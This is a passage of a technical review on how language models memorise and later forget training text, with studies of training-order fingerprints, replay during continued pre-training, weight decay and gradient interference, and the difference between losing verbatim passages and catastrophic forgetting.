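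One possible counterexample comes from *Apertus*, which reports that book passages planted in the first nine trillion tokens of training seemed to be more strongly memorised than those planted in the next three trillion. But these models were trained with a modified loss that kept verbatim recall at the level expected without memorisation. The difference is therefore small and the setting unusual, so this is weak evidence against the other results.

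### Training order as a fingerprint

The link between order and likelihood is reliable enough to identify a model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, consider a developer, Alice, who suspects that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy of her model. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the older writing still shows faintly.) Alice takes a random sample of her training texts and divides the probability that Bob's model assigns to each text by the probability that an unrelated model assigns to it, so that texts that are easy for any model don't dominate. Then she ranks the texts by this ratio and by training step, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings.

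If Alice shuffled her data at random and Bob's model has nothing to do with hers, her training order can't predict anything about his model. The correlation should then be zero apart from chance, whatever data Bob used. With *n* texts, she can calculate how surprising her result is from

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

which gives the p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this large if the models are unrelated.

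The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. At ρ = 0.01, the later of two randomly chosen texts has the higher ratio only about 50.3% of the time. With 10,000 texts, this correlation gives *t* = 1, which is too small to support Alice's claim. With a million, it gives *t* = 10 and a p-value below $10^{-22}$. A tiny p-value therefore shows that some trace of the order exists, but not that the model has memorised much of any text.

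Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six cases. Unrelated models gave p-values above 0.1. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. A Pythia model supposedly trained on the deduplicated Pile showed no trace of that dataset's order, but matched the order of the ordinary Pile with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

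The trace also remains after much more training. The researchers used the order of text from an early part of training to test a much later checkpoint.

| Model | Further training | Tokens per weight | Text tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9B | 147 billion tokens | 21 | 2.6 million tokens | $2 \times 10^{-66}$ |
| OLMo, 7B | 544 billion tokens | 78 | 64 million tokens | below $10^{-10}$ |
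| OLMo 1.7, 7B | 2,300 billion tokens | 329 | 256 million tokens | below $10^{-4}$ |

In the OLMo runs, the further training included the same corpus in a new random order, so the model saw many of the texts again. This repetition can't have created the correlation with the first order, because the new order was independent of it. But the runs don't show how long a trace of a text lasts if the model never sees that text again.

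Fine-tuning on other data comes closer to that situation. The order signal largely survived in models with at least 6.9 billion weights. It faded in three versions of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, where the p-value rose above $10^{-5}$ and, in two of them, was no better than chance. All three had also become much worse at predicting the original corpus. Their loss was 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3, a rise in perplexity from about 20 to between roughly 90 and 270.

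The results were much weaker when Alice had only text written by the model. The researchers counted short phrases shared between this text and each batch from the first 100,000 training steps. With 19 million tokens of output, the typical p-value was 0.0003 at step 100,000, between 0.04 and 0.09 over the next 30,000 steps, and 0.29 at step 143,000. Training order was no longer detectable in the model's text after 43,000 more steps, although it was still obvious in the model's probabilities after 70,000. The text-only test had less power to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that copying fades faster.

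### The cooldown and the merge

Many modern runs, like Comma's, end with a cooldown. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* follows OLMo 2 13B through this stage. Text from the cooldown became significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times in total. Within the run, the model still memorised text more when it was repeated more often.

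This recency effect appears in extraction as well as in likelihood, so it is more relevant to privacy and copyright than the faint ordering in Pythia. Its cause is harder to identify because cooldown text comes last, is seen while the learning rate is falling, and belongs to a different mixture. Any of these could make it easier to extract. A developer could separate these causes by moving some cooldown documents to the middle of training, or by running the cooldown on the original mixture.

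Developers may then merge several models by averaging their weights. The OLMo 2 study found that prefix attacks often extracted more text from merged models than from any of the original models, even though the merged models' average losses suggested less overfitting to the training data.

### When the old text stops coming

In ordinary pre-training, common passages recur until the end of training. A licence notice with 10,000 copies in a shuffled corpus would appear about once every 14 steps of a run as long as Pythia's. Continued pre-training without replay immediately stops this repetition for every passage, however common. The closest natural equivalent is in Kiyomaru and colleagues' study, where some frequent passages stopped appearing before the end of training and models recalled them less often. Checkpoint studies therefore probably understate how much common text models would forget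 after a complete change of corpus. Replay mainly protects common passages, which fits the larger drop in recall of single-copy text after the Danish run.

The cooldown result also affects how to interpret that comparison. If Comma behaves like OLMo 2, the text from its cooldown was the easiest to extract when the Danish training began. The Danish developers drew their replay from the same sources, so their run may have protected the passages that a prefix attack was most likely to find. Replay sampled from the whole original corpus might have given a different result.

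Checkpoint averaging could explain part of DFM Decoder's early drop in recall. If averaging ten checkpoints had made Comma's training text easier to extract, almost any further training could undo that. Researchers could check this without training anything, by running the same prefix attack on the ten checkpoints to see whether they recall about a tenth less than the averaged model does.

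## Why is some text forgotten and other text kept?

All the text a model trains on changes the same weights, so later text can undo the effect of earlier text. The simplest model in which this happens has a single weight. Suppose it estimates the average height of a long line of people. It takes one person at a time and moves its estimate *θ* a small fraction *η* of the way towards that person's height *x*:

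$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta x$$

This is gradient descent, the method used to train language models, applied to the squared error of the estimate, with learning rate *η*. Each step multiplies the existing estimate by 1 − *η* and adds the new person's height with weight *η*. After *k* more steps, the weight of that height is $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. With *η* = 0.01, a height keeps half its original weight after 69 more steps and less than 1% after 500.

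Suppose people's heights average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and one person is 270 cm tall. That person raises a running estimate of the average height by about a centimetre. After five hundred more people, less than a tenth of a millimetre of that rise remains. The estimate also varies by about 7 millimetres either way depending on who those later people are, so somebody who sees only the final estimate can't tell whether the very tall person was included. The learning rate makes that person's contribution shrink, and the random variation among later people makes it undetectable.

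Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on how detectable an early example can be in this kind of model. They imagine two training runs with the same starting point. One takes its first step on an example *v* and the other on its opposite, −*v*. Both then continue for *k* steps on random draws from the same normal distribution. The limit is

$$D_\alpha \le \frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

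where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily an observer can tell from the final model which of the two runs produced it. Zero means that nobody can. The order *α* sets how heavily the measure counts rare but revealing outcomes (it has nothing to do with the attack success rate that *α* stood for earlier). Σ describes the spread of the ordinary data, so $v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the squared size of the example in units of that spread. In words, twice as much further training halves the limit, and an example ten times as large raises it a hundredfold.

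The limit must hold for every learning rate, including very small ones, so it is usually far too high. With *η* = 0.01 and 500 steps, the exact expression in the proof is more than 2,000 times smaller. The two are close only when the learning rate approaches zero. The early example's contribution then hardly shrinks, and the example is only harder to pick out among *k* others. Jagielski and colleagues offer the result as intuition, because real data need not follow a normal distribution.

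### Forgotten by whom?

In the height example, the tall person's contribution never reaches zero. Random sampling hides it only from an observer who doesn't know the sample. Somebody who knows the starting estimate and the height of everyone in the line, in order, can calculate the final estimate with and without the tall person and see which result matches the actual one. The two results always differ, because each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − *η*, which isn't zero.

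Jagielski and colleagues trained a small classifier of clothing images on batches in a fixed order, then gave an attacker the complete training set and that order. The attacker repeated the training with and without the target examples and compared the results with the real model to infer whether those examples had been used. For examples from the fifth epoch, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs. The researchers attribute the remaining 3% to small random differences in how graphics processors calculate. An attacker who didn't know the training set and order did steadily worse as training went on.

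An example can therefore seem forgotten to one observer while another can still detect it from the same weights. The attacker in this experiment is unusual because they already have all the data and lack only the answer to one yes-or-no question. They couldn't use the attack to recover private text they had never seen. But developers often know the full history of their own models, which is why Alice could detect her training order in Bob's chatbot long after tests of exact recall had stopped detecting it. Adding random noise to the updates would hide the example even from an observer who knows the data order, as long as they can't reproduce the noise.

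In another case the researchers constructed, the trace is permanent and the observer doesn't need to know the order. It uses *k*-means, which sorts data points into a fixed number of groups by putting each point with the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. The data came from three clusters, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but the method was set to make only two groups, so the middle cluster had to join one of its neighbours.

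The first batch of data had ten points from each outer cluster, around −1 and 1, and in some trials a single point from the middle cluster, at −0.01. That point is slightly closer to −1 than to 1, so it joins the left group and pulls its centre to about −0.91. When 100 more points from each cluster are added, most of the middle cluster is closer to the shifted left centre and joins that group. Without the early point, the middle cluster is slightly closer to 1 and joins the right group. More data of the same kind only reinforces either outcome. In 200 trials, the researchers could tell from the result with 97% accuracy whether the early point had been included.

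Language models also have many possible end states, so an early text could in principle tip training permanently towards one of them. Jagielski and colleagues found no sign of this in their image, speech and language models, though they note that existing attacks don't look for it. Such a trace would also be very different from verbatim memorisation. Someone looking at the final groups could tell that something had tipped the balance, but couldn't work out that its value was −0.01.

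### How fast must old updates fade?

Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If the learning rate at step *t* is $\eta_t$ and the weight decay setting is *λ*, each step multiplies what remains of earlier updates by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. Bordt and colleagues multiplied these factors together and compared the product with how fast their models forgot exam questions planted in their training text. The models forgot faster than the product fell, so the product is an upper limit on how much of an old update can survive, and training on new text can leave even less. They conclude from the published settings of several large models, including Llama 3 405B, that these models have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

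Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma with a weight decay of 0.2. With that setting and Comma's learning rates, a single update from roughly the first 170,000 of the 239,000 steps would shrink to less than a tenth of its original size by the end of training. Most of the text the finished model could recite had therefore presumably appeared again later in training, which is likely because the average text appeared more than four times.

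The Danish run had a low learning rate, so weight decay would have had much less effect. If the run used the same decay setting, all 76,000 steps together shrank Comma's old updates by at most 14%. Recall wouldn't necessarily fall by the same amount, because a model can often still recite a passage after its weights shrink slightly. Weight decay alone could then have erased little, so most of any forgetting would have to come from training on the new text.

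### Why common text needs repeating

A model with billions of weights has room for texts that don't interfere with each other. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, published in September 2026, measures how much texts interfere with each other in the Pythia models. For any text, there is one direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest. Training on one text also lowers the loss on another if their directions are similar, in which case their gradients are said to be aligned. It raises the loss on the other text if the directions are opposed, and has no effect if they are at right angles.

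The study splits each weight update into parts, such as the contribution of one training sequence or of weight decay. Each part changes the loss on a given text by

$$\Delta \text{loss} = -\,S \times U \times \cos\varphi$$

where *S* is how sensitive the loss on that text is to movements of the weights, *U* is the size of the part, and *φ* is the angle between the part and the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

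For each model, the researchers chose 32 memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data, 32 memorised sequences with five or fewer, and 64 similar sequences it had not memorised. They excluded program code and repetitive text. At 33 checkpoints, they inserted these sequences into a batch of ordinary training text and calculated the update that the batch would have produced.

In the one-billion-weight model, memorised sequences were better aligned with their own updates than unmemorised ones. The average cosine was between 0.3 and 0.4 for common memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorised sequences, and about 0.18 for unmemorised sequences. (The cosine is below 1 because the optimiser, which sets the size of each change, rescales the change to every weight separately.) One exposure therefore moves the model further towards reciting some texts than others.

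Updates from other training text worked against the memorised common sequences from step 256 of 143,000, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these sequences. The average effect of other text on the memorised rare sequences was close to zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one copy of a licence notice lowers the model's loss on it by 0.3, and every batch without a copy raises it by 0.01. A copy every 30 steps keeps the loss level, but if the copies stop, the loss starts to rise at once. If other batches have no effect on the loss for a rare poem, a few copies could keep it memorised indefinitely. The researchers use this difference to explain why common text needs so many copies while some rare text needs hardly any.

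However, the rare group contains only sequences that the final model still reproduces, which excludes any that later training overwrote. The results therefore don't show that rare text is generally safe from being overwritten. The unmemorised sequences also had an average alignment with other text close to zero, so a lack of interference isn't enough for text to be memorised.

This selection may also explain why single-copy passages declined most in the Danish comparison. The rare passages that Comma could still reproduce at the end of its training had stayed memorised through a great deal of English text. They hadn't been exposed to training on Danish, which may change the weights in ways that English did not. Common passages face more interference in ordinary training, but replay during the Danish run repeatedly restored some of them. If this explanation is right, common passages should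 decline much faster in a run without replay.

The measurements also helped the researchers predict, at step 10,000, which of the 128 sequences the 6.9-billion-weight model would recite at the end of training. A simple classifier was right 77% of the time when it used only the current loss, and 88% when they added sensitivity, update size and the alignments. The loss measures how well the model predicts a passage now, and the added measures carry information about how well the model will retain it as training continues. With only 128 sequences, the exact percentages are uncertain.

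The evidence comes from simulated updates. The public checkpoints don't include the optimiser's record of recent steps. The researchers therefore left out momentum, which carries part of each update into the next ones, and estimated how the optimiser would have rescaled the updates. They acknowledge that both choices could bias the results.

### Where the memorised text is

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Don't Forget!* found that memorisation was spread across all the layers but concentrated in the lower ones. Changes to the lower layers affected the loss on memorised sequences most, and the sequences' alignment with their own updates was highest there, particularly in the feed-forward blocks. The damage that other text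 did to common sequences was also concentrated low in the stack, in the four lowest layers.

To check whether they had found the right weights, the researchers ranked the weights by how much each one's change had lowered the loss on the 64 memorised sequences, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. They left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, because removing those damaged the model's predictions in general. In the one-billion-weight model, removing about two weights in every 100,000 stopped it from reciting any of the 64 sequences and raised its loss on the unmemorised sequences by less than 0.1. Similar removals worked in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

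Most of the removed weights were in attention heads. In models of up to a billion weights, disabling a single head in the lowest layer left them able to recite only six of the 64 sequences and raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. In larger models, no single head the researchers tried had this effect.

One head can't store the text of 64 unrelated passages in 20,000 weights, but it may supply something that the model needs to recite any of them. An exact-match test can also make a small disturbance look like complete erasure. The researchers tested the removals on the same sequences they had used to choose the weights, so it isn't clear how much other memorised text the model lost. The result suggests that continued pre-training could stop a model from reciting many passages at once if the new text happened to disturb a few shared weights, even if most of what the model had stored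 about those passages was intact.

### How often did the Danish run revisit each text?

DFM Decoder trained on about 10 billion tokens of replayed English, about 2% of a corpus that Barmina and colleagues put at 463.6 billion tokens. The other 20 billion tokens were Danish, nearly three passes through a corpus of 6.83 billion.

The first corpus size is in Comma tokens, but the second is in Llama 3 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues built Comma's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, from their mostly English corpus, so it probably splits Danish into more tokens than Llama 3's does. If it needs 30% more, the Danish corpus contains 8.9 billion Comma tokens and the run made about 2.3 passes over it. The difference in units doesn't affect the 2% figure for English.

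But the replayed 2% of the corpus came only from the sources in Comma's cool-down. If those sources made up a quarter of the corpus, for example, the run would have revisited nearly 9% of their text and none of the text from other sources.

Setting that aside, the number of copies determines how often a passage would come up in the replay.

| Copies in the English corpus | Expected appearances in the Danish run |
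|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 46 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 216 |

Recall fell by about 10% both for passages with 10 to 99 copies and for those with at least 100, compared with about 30% for single copies. If only replay protected repeated text, passages with 10 to 99 copies should have declined more than those with at least 100, because many of them would never have appeared in the Danish run. Extra copies in the original training probably helped too, by making the passages so likely that the model could lose some of that probability and still recite them. This argument is rough, because the published figures are rounded and the replay was uneven, but it suggests that what Comma had already learned mattered at least as much as what the Danish run repeated.

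### Which influences matter most?

The evidence supports a tentative ranking of the likely influences, from most to least important. Bordt and colleagues provide the clearest numbers for three of them. They measure how many percentage points higher a model scores on planted exam questions than on unseen ones.

| Influence | Direct test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies, in a 350-million-weight model | 11, 25, 44 and 51 points |
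| Learning rate | Image models, with a constant change or a sudden cut (Jagielski and colleagues) | Little effect from a constant change, a large one from a cut |
| Length of training | 12 copies, in a 124-million-weight model | 18 points after 5 billion tokens, no clear difference after 37 billion |
| Overlap of new and old text | None on memorised passages | – |
| Model size | 4 copies, in models with 124, 350, 774 and 1,600 million weights | 6, 11, 16 and 16 points |

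The number of copies comes first because studies of images, speech and text all agree that it matters, as does the Danish comparison. The exam figures measure forgetting less directly than they appear to. The copies were spread over the whole of training, so the figures combine how much a model learned from them with how much it later lost. The same is true of the figures for training length, since a longer run also spreads the 12 copies further apart. But the experiments in which the planted text stopped early and clean text followed show that training length itself matters.

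The learning rate and the length of training are best considered together. In the height model, $(1-\eta)^k$ is close to $e^{-\eta k}$, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 erase about as much as 100 steps at 0.01. This explains how a run with as many steps as the Danish one could erase so little. It also suggests why changing the rate for a whole run made little difference in the image models, since a higher rate strengthens the effect of both the old examples and the new ones that overwrite them. In continued pre-training, however, the new rate can be very different from the old one. The learning rate ranks above length here because developers can easily vary it a hundredfold, but no published study appears to have changed only the learning rate of a continued pre-training run and then measured verbatim recall.

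Overlap is the least certain entry. Given the alignment results, English legal text could plausibly disturb memorised English more than Danish newspapers do, or reinforce some of it. Researchers could get a first answer without a new training run by calculating how well the gradients of passages that Comma recites align with those of a Danish batch and of an English one.

Results conflict on how model size affects forgetting. Size made little difference to most of the image models, but *Don't Forget!* found that training on other text and weight decay did less damage to common memorised sequences in larger Pythia models. If tokens per weight are the right measure, as the OLMo results suggested, 30 billion tokens of Danish would erase less from a 70-billion-weight model than from Comma, because the larger model would see a tenth as many tokens per weight.

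## Is losing memorised text the same as catastrophic forgetting?

Losing memorised text is different from catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of skill, in which the model gets worse at a whole kind of text, including documents it has never seen. A model that loses memorised text can no longer reproduce passages from particular documents it was trained on. Continued pre-training can therefore end in four ways, with both losses, neither, or either one alone.

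| Skill at the old kind of text | Old passages | Loss on fresh text of the old kind | Extraction of old passages | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Steady | Steady | DFM Decoder, which kept nearly all of Comma's English ability and about nine-tenths of its recall |
| Kept | Lost | Steady or falling | Falls | The Hubble model that saw its planted passages only in the first quarter of training |
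| Lost | Kept | Rises | Steady | Invented: a model that writes clumsy English but still recites a software licence |
| Lost | Lost | Rises | Falls | Probably the three small Pythia models whose perplexity on their old corpus at least quadrupled after fine-tuning |

The last case is only probable because Kuditipudi and colleagues measured a faint trace of training order in those Pythia models, not extraction.

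Researchers need to measure both extraction and loss on fresh text. Loss on fresh text wouldn't reveal that the Hubble model forgot its passages, because the model was still getting better at English while it forgot them. Extraction alone can't be used to tell that model from one that has lost both its passages and its English. Researchers also need to use English prompts for both measurements, since DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish when it gets no prompt.

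Even both measurements together cannot show whether a model stopped reciting a passage because it lost that passage or because its English got worse in general. Suppose its loss on an old passage rises from 0.1 to 1.1 while its loss on fresh English rises from 2.2 to 3.2. The model can no longer recite the passage, but its loss there is still 2.1 lower than on unseen text, the same gap as before. It fails to recite because its English was damaged, which only a comparison with unseen passages can reveal.

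### How much replay does a skill need?

Researchers usually measure catastrophic forgetting as a rise in loss on held-out documents or a fall in benchmark scores, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured both. Besides the German run described earlier, they continued training the same 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of newer English text. Its loss on the old corpus, the Pile, was 2.17 before either run.

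| Replay share | Pile loss after German | German loss | Pile loss after newer English | Newer English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 2.21 | 2.51 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | – | – |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| New model trained on both corpora | 2.26 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.53 |

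Replay of 1% prevented about half of the damage from training on German and two-thirds of the damage from training on newer English. Replay also reduced the drop in exam scores. The average on English tests fell from 34.0 to 29.2 after German without replay, but only to 32.5 with 25% replay. A model with ten billion weights behaved much like the small one. Training on newer English raised its Pile loss from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay and to 1.79 with 5% replay.

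The peak learning rate mattered, but the length of the warm-up to it, which the researchers varied from zero to 2% of the run, made no lasting difference. Since raising the rate again itself causes some forgetting, they also propose schedules that hold it constant across datasets and lower it only at the end.

One per cent of the German run is two billion tokens, less than 1% of what the model had originally trained on, so almost none of the old documents appeared again. Barmina and colleagues suggest that replay limited the loss of memorised text in DFM Decoder and cite Ibrahim and colleagues, but the cited results are evidence only about skill.

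### The drift account

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a paper from May 2026, argue that learning something new need not cause forgetting at all. On their account, a model forgets because its predictions on the old kind of text drift, and ordinary training on new text does nothing to hold them in place. They add a term that does:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

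where *λ* sets how strongly old text counts. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text. It can also be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's:

$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

Here *x* runs over all possible texts, and *D* is zero only if each text has the same probability under both models. The old text can be real, or a frozen copy of the original model can generate it from only a start marker.

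The main language experiment trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then on ten million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics but got worse at predicting web pages. With the KL term, it learned the mathematics with little damage, and generated text worked as well as real text. Using the ordinary next-token loss on old text instead worked slightly less well. When only LoRA's added weights were trained, the model learned less and forgot more.

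They then fine-tuned a Llama chat model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's original training corpus isn't public, so they replayed either text generated by the model itself or text from OLMo 3's corpus. With either source, the KL term nearly eliminated the fall in the model's exam scores. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was learning a second unfamiliar corpus.

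Replay stopped working when the model had no spare capacity. The researchers compared two models with six million weights, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With the KL term, the lightly trained model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Comma was trained on about 290 tokens per weight, which is between the two, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether a lack of spare capacity contributed to its forgetting.

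Lower learning rates in fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new text. Replay prevented most of the forgetting even at a high learning rate.

Drift explains lost skills almost by definition, because a model whose predictions on old text haven't changed will do as well on that text as before. The substantive findings are that the model's own output is enough to keep those predictions from changing, and that capacity limits how far this works. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 46 million weights that learned one new task, whereas DFM Decoder has seven billion weights and its second run covered 30 billion tokens.

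Because *D* is an average over the original model's outputs, losing a memorised passage that the model rarely writes barely changes it. In the earlier example, each token of a 50-token passage falls in probability from 0.99 to 0.51, which makes the passage practically impossible to sample. The natural logarithm of the passage's probability falls by about 33. If the original model writes the passage in one output per billion, this change adds at most 0.00000003 to *D*, which is far too little for the penalty to prevent the loss. If it writes the passage in one output per thousand, the contribution is a million times larger. A model can therefore have almost no average drift and still lose thousands of rare passages, although zero drift on every possible input would preserve them all.

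### The same documents, or more of the same kind?

A developer could replay the original documents that contain a memorised passage, new documents of the same kind, or text that the model generates. All three can protect a skill, but only replaying the original documents is certain to repeat the passage.

Generated text may repeat more of the training corpus than one would expect. Comma often copies from its corpus when it gets no prompt, and the copied text is not limited to licences and program code. Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of its unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in the corpus. A developer who used such outputs as replay data would rehearse memorised text, mostly text that the model already produces readily. Using fresh documents instead would rehearse only what they share with the old ones.

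No published study appears to have compared how these kinds of replay affect verbatim recall. The closest experiment tested recall of facts. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a model with half a billion weights on facts about 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 more. They tested the model on facts about the original people, using sentences it hadn't trained on. Before the second round of training, it got the first token of the answer right in 95% of cases and the whole answer right in 83%.

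| Replay, at 10% of the new mixture | First token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| Text generated from a general prompt | 62.6% | 40.5% |
| Text generated from well-chosen snippets of the new data | 64.7% | 44.8% |
| Two biographies each for half the people | 82.8% | 59.7% |
| One biography for every person | 94.2% | 78.1% |

When only half the biographies were replayed, the model must have remembered many of the people in the other half too. Even if it got every first token right for the replayed half, it got at least 66% right for the rest, compared with 25% without replay. More plausibly, it got 94% right for the replayed half, as it did under full replay, and about 72% for the rest. For whole answers, the same method gives estimates of 78% and 41%. Replaying some people's biographies therefore protected a good deal of what the model had learned about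 the others, but its estimated accuracy on those others was still about 22 points lower on the first token and 37 points lower on the whole answer. A 50-token passage might depend still more on being replayed itself, because reproducing it requires far more exactness than naming a university.

These results also suggest limits to the finding that generated text is as good as real text. Marek and colleagues measured average loss and exam scores, for which a representative sample is enough. Wang and colleagues asked about particular people, and a model generating at random may never mention many of them. The generated text in Wang and colleagues' first method was also very repetitive. But they trained on that text with ordinary next-token prediction, and a KL penalty might have worked better.

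Mixing unrelated text into later training can also protect memorised facts. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answered questions on all of them correctly. After they fine-tuned it on a second set of facts, its accuracy on the original trivia questions averaged 39.8%. When they mixed two parts general text with one part new facts in the second stage, accuracy was 90.6%. They had checked that the general text didn't overlap with the facts.

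The protection was weaker for arbitrary strings, which are more like verbatim text. For random keys paired with random eight-character values, accuracy was 13.5% without mixing, 27.8% with general text, and 41.6% when the researchers replayed a tenth of the pairs. The replayed pairs can account for at most 10 of those 41.6 percentage points, so the model still recalled at least 35% of the pairs that were not replayed. Since one random pair holds no information about another, practice at the task must have helped the model produce what it had already stored.

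Mixing in general text didn't always help. When the second stage was mathematics, code or chat instead of facts, accuracy on the trivia questions was 56.3% with general text and 57.9% without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly the second stage's updates oppose the stored facts, which is the gradient interference described earlier. These were also small fine-tuning runs on facts the model had only just learned, so the percentages are weak evidence about a finished model's older memories.

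Researchers could use existing models to test directly whether replay protects only the documents it contains. Ibrahim and colleagues, who have released most of their checkpoints, replayed the Pile in its original order. Their 200-billion-token German run with 25% replay therefore repeated only about the first 50 billion tokens of the first run. Researchers could take passages that occur once in the Pile, some from the replayed part and some from the rest, and measure how much less likely each became after German training with and without replay. If replay protects only what it contains, the two German models should differ on the replayed passages but hardly at all on the others. The test would have to use probabilities instead of exact matches, because a model with 405 million weights recites little.

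### The wording and the fact

Developers often want a model to forget a document's wording but remember its content. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured memory for wording and content separately. They took three checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and resumed training on its usual data, adding passages about invented things such as a government of Mars. In one version, they showed the model the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, they used a new paraphrase each time. They then continued ordinary training without the passages.

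The researchers tracked the probability of a short missing phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that followed from several parts of the passage. If ℓ is the logarithm of that probability, the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

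*R* fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *t*:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A larger decay constant *a* means faster forgetting.

| Passages shown as | Test sentence | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Original wording | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
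| Exact copies | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Exact copies | Combined facts | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Original wording | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | Combined facts | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Memory of wording and facts faded at nearly the same speed. The ability to combine facts started from a smaller gain but usually lasted longer. Exact copies produced a bigger initial gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, so the two were about level after 2,000 steps. The last checkpoint forgot exact copies more slowly because its learning rate was lower, and this difference disappeared when the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate.

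The test of "original wording" required only a phrase of a few tokens, not a passage, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that a model can lose a text but keep its content. Suppose a model would give each token of an unseen passage a probability of 0.10, and training raises that to 0.98. If 90% of the gain in log probability remains, each token has a probability of about 0.78. When the model samples its output, it still gets a one-token answer right 78% of the time, but its chance of getting every token of a 50-token passage right falls from 36% to about four in a million. It would still recite the passage if it always chose the most likely token. Once half the gain is lost, however, the probability per token is 0.31, and 50 correct choices in a row become unlikely by any method. If all tokens decay equally, the model therefore stops being able to recite a passage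 long before it loses a fact that can be stated in a few tokens.

Models do forget facts, however, and how much they forget may depend on what the new text is about. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four models on invented concepts, then on unrelated biographies, and tested their recall of the concepts in unfamiliar wording. The concepts that the models had learned most strongly also lost the most, partly because they had the most to lose. In a separate experiment, an eight-billion-weight model gave correct answers about a concept an average probability of 0.78 when it learned the concept alongside 100 similar ones, and 0.89 alongside 100 dissimilar ones. This suggests that training Comma on Danish newspapers may do fairly little harm to its recall of American case law, while new legal text might interfere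 more.

### Does reciting a passage take general skill?

The main argument against separating the two kinds of forgetting is that recitation uses the model's general ability. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper about training models to recite less, reports, citing Huang and colleagues among others, that models become better at language and recite more over the same stretch of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment is more direct evidence, because their model completed most of its test sequences without having trained on an exact copy. A model that lost its English would presumably also lose whatever part of its recall depends on this kind of skilled guessing.

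General ability isn't enough to reproduce longer and less predictable text. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text, then tested whether they could produce the last 50 tokens of an invented document. The models soon reproduced the endings of documents they had trained on, but almost never those of unseen documents in the same style. General ability alone didn't produce the memorised endings, so a model could lose them without losing general ability.

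Skill also does not depend on reciting passages. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing duplicates from a corpus greatly reduced memorisation without hurting performance on other tasks. That result concerns passages a model never memorised. The Hubble model is better evidence about forgetting, because it memorised its passages and then lost them while its training on ordinary English continued.

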